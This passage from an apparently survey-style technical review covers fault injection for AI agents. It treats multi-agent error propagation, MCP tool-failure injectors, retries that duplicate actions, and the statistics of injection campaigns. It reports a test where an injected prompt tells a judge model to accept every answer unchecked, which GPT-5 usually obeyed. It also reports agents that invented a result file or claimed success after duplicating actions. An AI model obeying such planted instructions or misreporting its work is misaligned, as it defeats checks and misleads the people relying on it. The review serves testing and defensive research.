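For the blind-trust fault, the injector tells the judge to accept every answer without checking it, then inserts errors into the answers. GPT-5 usually followed the instruction and let the errors through, while DeepSeek-V3 often didn't follow it. This shows how the models respond to a harmful prompt, but not which one is better at spotting mistakes. GPT-5 did better on MetaGPT's hallucination test, which is more relevant here. Duplicated and misdirected messages had little effect on MetaGPT, which filters them with fixed rules and kept a score above 93%.

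Jia and colleagues also conclude that feedback loops protect against planning mistakes, because Table-Critic scored above 89% with these faults, while MetaGPT scored as low as 43.8%. But the two systems did different tasks, so the loop may not explain the whole gap.

The scores also partly reflect chance. Each system attempted each task once without faults, and Camel solved at most 37.8%. On a second fault-free attempt, it would probably have failed some of the tasks it had solved. Repeating the fault-free runs would show how much of the drop the faults caused.

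### Following an invented figure to the final answer

Suppose a company asks a group of agents what 240 laptops will cost. The supplier's price list says €900 each, so the correct answer is €216,000. The injector adds a false sentence to the planner's message, which says that orders of more than 200 laptops get a 15% discount. The error then passes through four stages:

1. The planner's message goes out with the invented discount. A program could stop it here if every figure had to refer to a line in the price list.
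2. A second agent calculates 240 × €900 × 0.85 = €183,600. The arithmetic is correct, and the agent has no reason to doubt the discount unless it can see the price list.
3. A checker repeats the multiplication, gets the same result and approves it. With the price list, it could see that there is no discount.
4. The final answer is €183,600, which is €32,400 too low. A separate estimate based directly on the price list would reveal the difference.

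A search for "15%" in the final answer would miss this error, because the answer gives only the total. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a better test, under which an agent has adopted a false claim if its output implies the claim or if its conclusion would no longer hold without the claim. By this test, the final agent has adopted the discount even though it doesn't mention it, but a checker that quotes the discount to reject it hasn't.

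Where a fault is injected also affects how easily the system can recover. *When Messages Go Wrong* describes an injector that changes a message after the sender has written it, so the planner's conversation history still contains the correct price. If the checker asks about the discount, the planner can say that there isn't one. AgentChaos comes closer to a real hallucination because it changes the model's response before the planner's program stores it. The false discount then becomes part of the planner's history, and the planner may confirm it when asked.

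Extra connections between agents help when a message gets lost, but they can also spread a false claim. In the model of Xie and colleagues, the chance that an agent newly adopts a claim in the next round is

1 − (1 − β*s*₁)(1 − β*s*₂)…

Here *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the probabilities that each agent sending it messages has already adopted the claim, and β is the chance that one such agent passes it on. In their decentralised system, β was 0.37. An agent that receives messages from three agents that have adopted the claim therefore has a 1 − 0.63³, or 75%, chance of adopting it in the next round. The formula treats the effects of the three messages as independent.

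### Plausible and recurring mistakes

Many injected errors are too easy to notice. MCP-Injector, a tool described in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), can replace random characters or swap words. In the laptop example, a random swap might produce "€900 each for orders above purple", which almost any checker would reject. An invented discount would be harder to notice because it looks normal. Huang and colleagues found that performance dropped more when code was well formed but didn't do what the task required than when it had syntax errors.

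A language model can write plausible errors, but its instructions can bias the results. The prompt in *Aegis* (2025) requires each error to be subtle enough to pass an initial review and also to make the task fail. The prompt is useful for producing examples of harmful errors, but the results can't show what share of a model's mistakes are harmful because the prompt rules out harmless ones.

Generated errors are also harder to control. In a test on the cloud software OpenStack, *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) found that software faults generated by a language model caused a wider variety of failures than those from a rule-based injector, but the rule-based injector was more controllable and repeatable. Saving the generated errors and reusing them would make the tests repeatable but would not remove the bias.

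Real mistakes also depend on the question. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time on average, and a system asks it each question three times and takes the majority answer. If the mistakes are independent and the wrong answers agree with one another, the majority is wrong in

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

of cases. If the model instead always fails on the same 10% of questions, the majority is wrong in 10% of cases and voting doesn't help at all. An injector that picks answers to corrupt at random would make voting look much better than it is.

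The same problem affects systems that look up evidence again. In one experiment by Zhou and colleagues, where messages contained false content, checking the evidence and fetching it again raised the success rate from 33.3% to 77.8%, as high as without faults. This worked because the original source was still correct, but a model that misreads a page may misread it the same way the second time.

Whether a model corrects an error can even depend on who seems to have made it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave 14 models the same error either in the user's message or at the start of their own answer. If *A* is the share of correct final answers when the error seems to be the model's own, and *B* the share when it seems to be the user's, the blind spot is

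1 − *A*/*B*.

The blind spot averaged 64.5%. At that level, a model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors would recover from only about 28% of identical errors in its own answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. All 14 models tested were non-reasoning models, and the gap is probably smaller for today's reasoning models, which often write "Wait" or similar words unprompted. But an injector should still place an error where the real mistake would appear. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) applies the same idea to checking by having the model review its work in a new session, where the text no longer looks like its own.

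### Reusing recorded mistakes

Recorded mistakes solve part of the realism problem because a real model made them on a real question. Tsui used 448 of them from PRM800K, a collection of maths solutions written by language models. An injector could do the same with agents by inserting the recorded wrong output whenever the system receives the question that produced it.

Real mistakes can be much harder to catch than artificial ones. Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, then showed each model its own errors as if they came from someone else. The models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. The rate is low partly because the selection excluded any mistake that a model had already corrected. In many of the remaining cases, the model may have lacked the knowledge to answer correctly. A checker that uses the same model as the planner may miss the planner's mistakes for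 the same reason.

The main objection to recorded mistakes is that they go out of date. A newer model may no longer make them and may easily spot them in an older model's output. A checker tested on an old collection would then look better each year, even if it still missed current models' mistakes. Old recordings remain useful for checking that an update hasn't made the checker worse, but not for estimating how often the system will fail.

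For that estimate, engineers would need to collect new mistakes from each new model. They could run the model many times on tasks with known answers and save every wrong output, along with the question and how often the mistake recurred. The injector could then insert each mistake at its measured rate. Collecting mistakes takes more runs as models improve. If a model is wrong 1% of the time, collecting 100 mistakes takes about 10,000 runs, and if it is wrong 0.1% of the time, it takes about 100,000. The method also works only where someone can tell that an answer is wrong, which excludes much of the open-ended work given to agents.

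## How can realistic tool failures be injected into AI agents?

Tool failures are easier to inject than a model's own mistakes, because they reach the agent as structured messages that an injector can imitate. Choosing which failures to inject is harder. Most designers pick them by hand, but MCP-Injector, released in October 2026, takes its mix of faults from thousands of problems that developers had reported.

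### The tool call as an injection point

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common interface between agents and tools. The agent contains an MCP client, and each MCP server offers one or more tools. To use a tool, the client sends the server the tool's name and arguments, such as a city for a weather forecast. The server returns a result or an error, which the agent's software passes to the model.

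*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* describes MCP-Injector as a proxy, a program that sits between the client and the real servers. Neither side needs any changes. The proxy handles each call in four steps:

1. **Observe.** It reads the tool's name, the arguments and the context.
2. **Decide.** It selects a fault using the fault profile, any fault that is still active, and random numbers from a fixed starting value.
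3. **Act.** It forwards the call and may alter the reply, or it produces an error or a hang without contacting the server.
4. **Record.** It logs what it did.

Because the starting value is fixed, the same sequence of calls always gets the same faults, but the agent may still make different calls on a second run.

A permanent fault affects every later call, a transient fault affects one call, and an intermittent fault can come and go over several calls. MCP-Injector combines these three kinds of persistence with six fault operators:

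| Fault operator | What the agent receives | Share of the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | An error message instead of a result | 71.2% |
| Incorrect output | A reply with about 35% of its words replaced | 13.7% |
| Silent drop | No reply | 8.2% |
| Invalid output | A reply of the wrong data type | 4.0% |
| Delayed response | The reply, 30 seconds late | 1.5% |
| Minor mistake | A reply with small changes to about 8% of its words | 1.4% |

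### From developers' reports to a fault profile

In September 2025 the researchers collected 1,774 public repositories of MCP servers. They downloaded up to 200 recent issues (problem reports and requests) and pull requests (proposed code changes) from each, and combined each discussion into a single text, called a thread. They then filtered these by keyword and removed duplicates, build problems and texts in other languages, leaving 57,240 threads.

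GPT-4o then classified each thread by type of failure and persistence. It found no failure in 42,411 threads. Another 13,824 had both a clear type and a clear persistence, and the profile weights each combination by its share of these 13,824 threads. For example, permanent explicit errors account for 9,075 threads, or 65.6%. Permanent failures of all types make up 91.3% of the profile, intermittent failures 8.0% and transient failures 0.75%.

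As a check, two researchers independently classified 117 threads, and a third settled their disagreements. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa (which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement) of 0.93 for the type of failure and 0.80 for persistence. The description suggests that these figures compare the two researchers with each other. If so, they measure how consistently people apply the categories, not how often GPT-4o was right. The sample also contained at most five threads from each combination, so it included only five of the 42,411 threads classified as non-failures. If GPT-4o overlooked a failure in 5% of those 42,411 threads, the profile is missing about 2,100 reports.

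A larger problem is that developers report some faults more readily than others. They can reproduce a lasting fault and need somebody to fix it, but they rarely open an issue for a timeout that disappears on the next attempt. The researchers therefore call the result a stress profile. Its weights show how often developers reported each kind of fault relative to the others, not failure rates in operation.

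The profile also covers only faults that occur during a call. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026), which also draws on issue reports, lists 19 issues in which tools never became properly available to the agent, compared with 18 in the handling of tools' replies. MCP-Injector cannot imitate a missing tool because there is no call to intercept.

Issue reports rarely show how long a fault lasts in terms of calls, so the researchers had to set part of the timing by hand. Let *a* be the chance that an intermittent fault starts at a given call, and *d* the chance that it stops. In the long run, the share of faulty calls is

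*a* / (*a* + *d*).

They set *d* to 0.3, then chose *a* so that this share equalled the proportion of intermittent reports among all intermittent and permanent reports. For explicit errors, this proportion is 669 / 9,744, or 6.9%, which gives *a* = 0.022.

This calculation confuses the proportion of bugs that are intermittent with how often an intermittent bug appears. The released program instead uses *a* as the chance of a fault at each call while the intermittent fault is selected. An intermittent explicit error stays selected for about 4.3 calls and causes only 0.1 errors on average, so most intermittent faults never appear. Of the 1,905 faults injected in the experiment, only six were intermittent and three transient, so it in effect tested permanent faults.

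### What the faults did to agents

The experiment ran every combination of two models, three agent frameworks, three conditions and 25 tasks three times, for a total of 1,350 runs. The models were OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, with roughly 20 and 120 billion weights. The three conditions were no proxy, the proxy without faults, and the proxy with the full fault profile. Another model graded each answer from 0 to 10.

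The average task score fell from 8.08 with the fault-free proxy to 3.23 with faults. Agents still finished 420 of the 450 runs with faults, so most of the loss came from poor answers rather than crashes. No fault occurred in 55 of the 450 runs, either because the agent called no tool or because an intermittent fault never appeared. The average score in the other 395 runs was 2.72.

These faults were unusually severe. A permanent fault applied to every tool from the agent's first call, so an agent given a permanent explicit error had no working tools. That resembles a server outage or an expired password more than a bug in one tool. After 57% of the failed calls, the agents tried a different tool. Switching would often help with a real bug in one tool, but here the other tool usually had the same fault.

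The grading makes the drop harder to interpret. One agent scored zero after saying it could not reach its map tool and offering another approach. Another did a unit conversion from memory without calling the tool and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. Many operators would prefer an agent that admits the failure, at least where a wrong answer has serious consequences.

When faults were injected, the larger model kept no larger share of its fault-free score than the smaller one. The estimated difference was −0.009, but the 95% confidence interval (−0.39 to 0.37) includes a large advantage for either model. The paper's subtitle, "Scale Does Not Purchase Fault Tolerance", is therefore stronger than its evidence. The paper also tested only two models from one family, on one computer, so it can't settle the question for other models.

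The choice of framework may matter more, but this evidence is also weak. Agents built with LangChain, a popular framework, kept the largest share of their score. Agents built with the benchmark's own framework lost more, but they also called tools more often and encountered 8.6 faults per run, compared with 2.3 for LangChain.

### Injectors with hand-picked faults

Gupta (2025) chose the faults in *ReliabilityBench* and their weights without field data. In the medium setting, 17.5% of tool calls have a fault. A quarter of these faults are timeouts and a quarter are rate limits, where a service refuses a call because it has received too many. The rest are partial replies, changed data formats and outdated data.

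Gupta ran 1,280 trials with Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both far behind today's models. One set of trials compared the types of fault:

| Injected faults | Successful runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Timeouts only | 79 of 80 | 98.75% |
| Partial replies only | 78 of 80 | 97.5% |
| Mixture | 77 of 80 | 96.25% |
| Rate limits only | 75 of 80 | 93.75% |

Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm, but they caused only four more failures than timeouts did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap between the two agent designs may also be chance. ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and tool calls, recovered from 38 of 47 faults, while Reflexion, which also reviews its own failures, recovered from 35 of 52.

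The success rates in ReliabilityBench are far higher than the MCP-Injector scores might suggest, probably in large part because its faults don't persist across retries. ReliabilityBench draws a new random number for every call. If 17.5% of calls fail independently, three attempts in a row all fail only 0.5% of the time, whereas retrying never helps with a permanent fault in MCP-Injector.

AgentChaosBench, the collection of recorded runs for testing diagnosis methods, covers five applications and ten types of fault, with 25 runs of each type. The faults include failed, slow and misdirected tool calls. AgentChaosBench compared every faulty run with a fault-free run on the same input to check that the fault had left its intended trace. Delays in messages between agents were sometimes hard to see because the receiving agent's working time varied by more than the delay.

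*When Agentic Executions Fail* reports how well five language models diagnosed these records. The best, DeepSeek-v4-pro, named the right type of fault in 24.8% of cases, compared with about 9% for random guessing. It identified both the type and the location in 22%. It listed a failed tool among its top three guesses in 24 of 25 runs, but a corrupted tool reply in only four. Since every type of fault is equally common in the benchmark, the average is a poor guide to performance on a real mixture of faults.

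*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) combines fault injection with detailed logging. Its tool, llmmas-otel, can delay a tool call, report that the tool isn't installed, raise a timeout or return a malformed reply. It marks each injected fault in the log where it occurred, so engineers can compare a faulty run with a normal one step by step.

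Their published tests cover only delays to model calls and to messages between agents. In ChatDev, a group of agents that write software, delaying one model call by a second lengthened the run by 48 seconds on average, with a median of 14. Seyedghorban and colleagues interpret this as a cascade. But a pause doesn't change what the agents write, and runs of the same task can differ anyway, so some of the extra time may be ordinary variation.

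### How an error reaches the model

Two agents can react differently to the same injected error because their software presents it differently. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) studied this with 13 open models of 3 to 70 billion weights. In their first experiment, when a temporary error appeared only in the tool's reply, five of the six models retried the call in at most 37% of cases, even though retrying was the right response.

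The researchers then added a note restating the error, with an instruction to retry, correct the call or stop. The position of the note could matter as much as its content. Llama-3.3-70B normally stopped after 95% of errors that it could not fix. When the researchers deleted the failed call from the conversation and attached the note to the user's request, it stopped after 2% of them. When they kept the failed call and put the same note in a new user message, it stopped every time.

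They tested the new-message version on two benchmarks with injected tool failures. On ToolMaze, it raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points with smaller models and by 10.5 with larger ones. On Loud/Quiet, it made no measurable difference. They also gave a coding agent a task that required data from a service that refused access. The agent reported the problem in all 12 runs with the note, but invented a result file in five of the 12 runs without it.

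MCP-Injector's three frameworks pass errors to the model in different ways, and one may summarise earlier errors before the model sees them. This could explain some of the difference in results between the frameworks. Injection logs should therefore include the exact text that reached the model as well as the fault that the injector produced.

### When a retry does harm

Suppose an agent charges a customer €50. The payment service takes the money, but its reply gets lost and the agent sees a timeout. If the agent tries again, the customer pays €100. But the agent would see the same timeout if the request had never arrived, in which case giving up would leave the bill unpaid. The request could also be delayed and take effect later.

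Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested these cases with LIMBO, a simulation of six services such as billing, email and software deployment. A ledger records every action that takes effect. Li ran 25,930 trials with nine recent models. The table shows how often the strongest models duplicated an action, although they were instructed to do everything exactly once.

| What happened to the request | What the agent saw | Runs with a duplicate |
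|---|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply got lost | A timeout or server error | 0.5% |
| It took effect after the timeout | A timeout | 56% |
| It arrived twice | Success | 74% |

The strongest models handled lost replies well because they checked whether the action had happened before trying again. Weaker models duplicated 18% of the actions whose replies were lost. Checking first doesn't help when the request is still on its way, because the agent finds nothing, tries again, and then both requests take effect.

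Li proves that no strategy based only on checking can avoid this. The proof compares a request that never takes effect with one that takes effect after a delay δ. Until that delay has passed, the agent sees the same things in both cases. An agent that always completes the task in the first case must send the request again within some time *T*. If δ is longer than *T* plus any lag in the service's records, the agent also sends it again in the second case, and the action happens twice.

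Waiting longer helps only if the delay has a known limit. In one test, Li sampled delays evenly on a logarithmic scale from 40 seconds to two hours. The median delay was about nine minutes, but about 13% lasted more than an hour.

The usual way to prevent duplicate actions is an idempotency key, a unique label that the client sends with a request and repeats with every retry. The service carries out requests with the same key at most once. When every action in LIMBO accepted such a key, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% of runs. The remaining duplicates occurred because the agent left out the key on its first attempt or changed it on the retry. In 90% of all runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

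Many injectors can't reveal whether an agent's retries duplicate actions. MCP-Injector produces its explicit errors and silent drops without contacting the server, and ReliabilityBench returns timeouts without running the tool. A retry after such a fault can't duplicate anything, so an agent that retries everything looks safer than it is. A more realistic injector would sometimes forward the call, let it take effect, and then withhold the reply. The tester would also have to count the completed actions in the service's records, because the agent's final answer may look correct even if an action ran twice.

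In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) injected faults at specific points around an action. One fault, for example, crashed the agent's software after it had changed a support ticket but before it had recorded the change. Xu tested ten kinds of fault in 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux. Xu replayed 96 recorded model responses, so the results concern the surrounding software and not the models' judgment.

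When replies got lost or arrived late, three simple designs each repeated 66 of 100 actions, while the fully protected design repeated none. The other 34 actions were status changes that the target allowed only from a particular earlier status, so it rejected the second attempt.

Xu switched off the step that checks the target system after a crash but kept the protection against duplicates. No action occurred twice, but after each of the 100 crashes that followed a completed action, the software could not determine whether the action had taken effect. The fully protected design handled only about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. All the trials came from 24 constructed cases, so they cover a narrower range of situations than their number suggests.

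An agent probably can't tell from an error message whether a retry is safe. Mehan (2026), in *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, triggered 21 failures on ten public MCP servers. None of the replies indicated whether the client could safely repeat the call, and the July 2026 version of MCP has no standard field for this in a failed result. Mehan avoided timeouts and partly completed actions, where this information would matter most. Without this information, giving the model a note that a retry should succeed, as Woo and colleagues did, is safe only for tools that change nothing or that ignore repeated requests. Woo and colleagues acknowledge this and did not measure side effects.

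### What data would give real failure rates

The designer of a fault injector needs to know what share of calls fail. Issue reports don't provide this figure, because they count the problems developers noticed. One report can represent a million failed calls, and frequent failures such as rate-limit refusals may never be reported. Call logs do provide it, because they include successful calls as well as failed ones.

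Some companies already collect such logs. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) describes a gateway, a shared entry point to many MCP servers, that logs completed and failed calls and counts errors by tool, server and type. Published totals from a range of gateways would give real rates for visible errors, although each company's figures would depend on the tools it uses.

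The order of the calls also matters. Suppose a tool fails 100 times in 10,000 calls, a failure rate of 1%. If the failures are isolated, an immediate retry always works. If they come in five bursts of 20, a retry works after only five of the 100 failures. In the second case, researchers can calculate *a* = 5/9,900, or 0.05%, and *d* = 5/100, or 5%, from the log rather than guess these values as MCP-Injector's designers did.

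Logs also need to identify retries. In the MCP-Injector experiment, one agent called the same failing tool 12 times in a row, which a simple count would record as 12 separate failures. The logs from llmmas-otel can include a fingerprint of each call's arguments. Matching fingerprints would reveal repeated calls without publishing the arguments themselves.

Researchers cannot tell from the agent's logs alone whether an action took effect despite an error. They would have to match each request with the service's own records, using an identifier that both sides store. They also cannot use the agent's logs alone to identify wrong replies that look normal. To find these, they would have to check a random sample of apparently successful calls against an independent source. If one reply in 1,000 is wrong, they would need about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

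Incident records would add what caused each failure, how long the repair took and which tools failed together. The last of these would show how often a lasting fault breaks one tool and how often it breaks everything on a server, as MCP-Injector's permanent faults do.

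## How many injections are enough, and how can realism be tested?

To predict how often a system will fail, engineers must combine the failure percentage from an injection campaign with the fault rates from call logs and incident records, and measuring one more precisely doesn't correct errors in the other.

### From a chance of failure to a number of failures

If faults act separately, the expected number of failures over a period is

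λ₁*E*₁*p*₁ + λ₂*E*₂*p*₂ + …

with one product for each type of fault. The three terms are:

- **λ, the fault rate:** how many such faults occur per unit of use, for example per million GPU-hours or per thousand tool calls.
- ***E*, the exposure:** how much use there is during the period, in the same units.
- ***p*, the chance of failure:** the share of such faults that cause a failure. This is the only term that injection measures.

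Suppose type A faults cause a failure 1% of the time and type B faults 50% of the time. Two clusters each run for 10 million GPU-hours and have 100 faults.

| | Type A faults | Type B faults | Expected failures | Share of faults that cause a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 90 | 10 | 0.9 + 5 = 5.9 | 5.9% |
| Cluster 2 | 40 | 60 | 0.4 + 30 = 30.4 | 30.4% |

The values of *p* are the same in both clusters, but the second has five times as many failures. In the first cluster, type B makes up a tenth of the faults and causes 85% of the failures. The percentages alone can also mislead. With 1,000 faults in the same proportions, the first cluster would have 59 failures, more than the second, even though a smaller percentage of the first cluster's faults cause failures.

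Chip engineers use the same calculation. In *Characterizing and Improving the Resilience of Accelerators in Autonomous Robots*, Shah, Xue and colleagues (2021) estimate failures per billion hours for each part of a chip by multiplying the part's size in megabits by the raw fault rate per megabit and the chance that a fault there changes the output. The international safety standard IEC 61508 caps this rate at 10,000 at its least strict level and 10 at its strictest.

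A protection can increase a program's exposure to faults, which is easy to overlook. In *Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors*, Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk (2015) tested a small program with and without checksums and a second copy of its data. This protection cut the share of bit flips that caused a failure from 12.9% to 1.2%. But the protected program ran 32 times as long and used almost twice as much memory, so bits had 61 times as many opportunities to flip. The expected number of failures therefore rose almost sixfold.

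They also show that the percentage of harmless bit flips can rise without any added protection. An eight-instruction program had 128 combinations of bit and moment at which a flip could occur, and 48 of them led to a failure. Adding four instructions that do nothing raised the total to 192 but left the 48 unchanged, so the share of harmless flips rose from 62.5% to 75%. Adding a checker to an AI agent can create a similar problem, because a checker that doubles the number of model calls also doubles the opportunities for a faulty call.

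The fault rate and the chance of failure must also refer to the same event. Multiplying NVBitFI's failure percentage by the rate of all bit flips would predict too many failures, because NVBitFI never injects faults into unused storage.

### How many runs a campaign needs

A failure percentage from a random sample of faults has a margin of error. To estimate a share *p* to within ±*e*, a campaign needs about

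*n* = *z*² *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²

independent runs, where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The engineer doesn't know *p* in advance, so the safe choice is 0.5, which gives the largest *n*. For a margin of one percentage point, this is 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.01² = 9,604 runs. For 99% confidence it is about 16,600. Leveugle, Calvez and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Fault Injection*, proposed calculating the margin and the sample size for injection campaigns because published results from random samples came without any statement of confidence.

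A margin of one percentage point is too wide to be useful when failures are rare. Estimating a failure rate of 0.1% to within a tenth of its value takes about 384,000 runs. If a campaign of *n* runs produces no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate *p* is found by solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 300 runs without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, and after 3,000 it could be as high as 0.1%.

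The sample size also depends on how finely the engineer wants to break down the results. In *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections*, Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues held single bits of an image classifier's weights at 0 or 1. The network had 17.2 million such possible faults, and injecting them all as a reference took 37 days. A random sample of 16,625 faults was enough to give a margin of error of one percentage point for the whole network. But only 27 of those faults fell in the small first layer, and the average margin for individual layers was 1.57 points. For a second network it was 3.28 points. Estimating every bit position in every layer of the first network to within one point would take up to 4.9 million injections.

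More runs reduce only sampling error. In the two-cluster example, using the wrong mixture shifts the result by 24.5 points however many runs are done. The fault rate can also be less certain than *p*. If ByteDance's 18 confirmed incidents in 35 million GPU-hours were independent, they would be compatible with a long-run average of about 11 to 28 incidents over that many hours. When the rate is that uncertain, measuring *p* to the nearest point does little to improve a forecast.

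### Why injections into one prompt are not independent

The formula for *n* assumes that the runs are independent. Ten thousand faults injected into one prompt are not independent, because the prompt strongly affects whether a fault does harm. In Yamamoto and Matsuura's test with short factual questions, all the harm occurred on the 11% of questions that the model sometimes got wrong even without a fault. A campaign with ten randomly chosen questions would have a 31% chance of including none of these, and would then probably find no harm however many faults it injected.

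Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size. If each of *k* prompts receives *m* injections, the campaign is worth about

*km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent runs. Here ρ measures how similar the outcomes for one prompt are, from 0 (no more similar than outcomes for different prompts) to 1 (all the same). With ten prompts, 960 injections into each and ρ = 0.1, the 9,600 runs are worth only 99, and the margin grows from one point to about ten. Further injections hardly help, since the effective number can never exceed *k*/ρ, or 100. Injecting one fault into each of 9,600 prompts would avoid the problem at the same number of runs.

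The same applies to models and hardware. A large campaign on one model gives a precise result for that model but little information about others. When a developer estimates what share of defective GPUs a detector misses, the sample size is the number of GPUs tested, not the number of replays. A detector that catches all of 20 randomly chosen defective GPUs could still miss up to 14% of such GPUs, even if the test replayed each one a million times.

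Few published datasets make this easy to check. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for methods that detect failures in AI agents' work. It leaves out one large collection of injected failures, partly because the collection's records didn't identify which failures came from the same original run. The benchmark's own data has a related weakness. One fault, in which an agent relies on an outdated version of a file or value, could be injected at only 16 places, all within 6 of 660 runs.

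### Sampling rare but damaging faults

Random sampling wastes most of its runs when a few kinds of fault do most of the damage. Stratified sampling divides the faults into groups, estimates the chance of failure in each and combines the results using each group's natural share *W*:

*p* = *W*₁*p*₁ + *W*₂*p*₂ + …

The engineer can then inject faults from a rare group often without exaggerating the group's importance. For a fixed total, the best number of runs for each group is proportional to *W*√(*p*(1 − *p*)), so groups that are common (large *W*) or hard to predict (*p* near 1/2) get more runs.

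Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, use this method for bit flips in neural networks, grouping numbers by how much a particular flip would change them. On a small image classifier, they needed 34,934 injections and 28 minutes, compared with 740,354 injections and more than seven hours for an earlier method. Their estimates were also closer to the result of injecting every possible fault. How the results were weighted mattered as much as which faults were chosen, because on a larger model the earlier method's results matched theirs once they weighted both in the same way. Bires and colleagues assume single-bit flips and say they don't test whether this is realistic.

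Importance sampling is more general. The engineer injects damaging faults more often than they naturally occur and multiplies each failure by

(natural probability of the fault) / (probability of injecting it).

Suppose one fault in 1,000 is of a dangerous kind that ruins the run half the time, while the others do so once in 10,000 runs. The true failure rate is then 0.06%. A random sample of 10,000 faults would contain about ten dangerous ones and produce about six failures. The next table shows what happens if the engineer makes 500 of the 10,000 faults dangerous.

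| | Runs | Expected failures | Weight of each failure | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous faults | 500 | 250 | 0.001 / 0.05 = 0.02 | 5 |
| Other faults | 9,500 | 0.95 | 0.999 / 0.95 ≈ 1.05 | 1 |

The weighted estimate is 0.06%, which is correct. Without the weights, it would be about 2.5%. The weighted estimate is as precise as one from more than 50,000 random faults.

Many injectors save time by testing a stored bit only once between a write and the next read, because a flip at any point in that interval has the same effect. A value that stays in memory longer is more likely to suffer a flip, so its result needs a larger statistical weight. Researchers sometimes leave out these weights. When Schirmeier and colleagues did so with their own data, the share of harmless faults came out 9 to 33 percentage points too low.

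Both methods need a good estimate of how often each fault occurs naturally, and both miss failures caused by faults they never inject. *ISimDL* (2023) gives an example of the second problem. About 80% of the faults selected by an existing targeted method for neural networks caused errors, but the method covered only about 20% of the possible faults.

Some failures require a chain of events. For example, a machine crashes, a second one crashes during the recovery, and the rarely used code that handles this case contains a bug. *Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019) applies importance splitting, which reaches such failures one step at a time. When a simulation reaches the first event, the program saves its state and starts many new runs from there, then does the same at the next event. The chance of the whole chain is the product of the chances of its steps.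 If each of three steps has a 1% chance, the failure occurs about once in a million runs, and ordinary simulation needs about three million runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With splitting, 10,000 runs per step would produce about 100 successes at each step. Runs that start from the same saved state share a history, so they are not fully independent.

### Searching for the worst fault

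Other campaigns look for the most harmful faults, however unlikely. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) describes DriveFI, which tests the software of self-driving cars in a simulator. For each moment of a drive, a statistical model predicts whether a fault would leave the car less room than it needs to stop. Testing all 98,400 faults on the researchers' list would have taken 615 days. In under four hours, DriveFI selected 561 of them, and 460 of those created a hazard when injected. Another 5,000 injections, chosen at random and run over several weeks, created none.

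This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of the search. At least 460 of the 98,400 listed faults were hazardous, so 5,000 faults picked uniformly at random from that list should have included about 23 hazardous ones. The random experiments must have used a different mix of faults. They included single-bit flips in the GPU, only 1.93% of which affected the commands to the car, whereas the listed faults directly set outputs such as the throttle to an extreme value.

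Of the faults the search selected, 82% proved hazardous. This figure measures how well the search finds hazardous faults, but not how often a car will become unsafe by chance. By the 3/*n* rule, the random experiments put the chance of a hazard below about 0.06% per fault, but only for the mixture of faults they used.

A search suits questions about attackers who can choose the fault. They need only one that works, so a single harmful bit matters even if natural causes would almost never flip it. Searches are also good at finding bugs. Schirmeier and colleagues point out that an injected fault doesn't have to be representative to reveal a bug, but it must be representative to measure how well a protection works. To estimate natural risk, engineers could treat the faults found by a search as one group in a stratified sample, but they would still have to sample the remaining faults because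 the search may have missed some harmful ones.

### Testing whether an injector is realistic

The surest way to test an injector is to compare it with real failures that its designers did not use to build it. Three comparisons are possible:

| Test | What to compare | What remains unknown after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Error signatures | Which operations go wrong, which values and bits change, in what pattern and in what bursts | How often the faults occur |
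| Withheld incidents | The number, types and consequences of incidents that the designers set aside | Faults that nobody detected |
| Ranking of protections | The order of several detectors on injected faults and on real defective hardware | How much each detector helps |

The total-variation distance is one measure of how much two mixtures of faults or errors differ. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares of each type, so it is 0 for identical mixtures and 1 for mixtures with no types in common. For the two clusters above, it is (0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0.5. A match on a single summary figure is much weaker evidence that two mixtures are alike. For example, many mixtures of the four faults that Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues injected would match the neutron beam's share of critical errors. A stricter test would require one fixed mixture to match several features together,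 such as the critical share and the proportions of single, line and block errors.

Zhao and colleagues set five conditions for faults injected into agents' records, which catch problems that a comparison of averages would miss. The fault must correspond to a documented kind of failure. A simple program that knows only how the data was constructed must not be able to find it. Faulty and clean runs must otherwise look alike, the labels must not depend on any detector, and people must confirm that the fault is real. Their own data did not pass. In the first version, each injected fault broke a regular pattern in the record, and a program that looked only for that break found every fault. A detector could therefore have scored perfectly without being able to recognize agents' failures. The second version removed the break, but three of the five conditions remained undecided and the human check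 was still missing, so Zhao and colleagues don't use either version as evidence.

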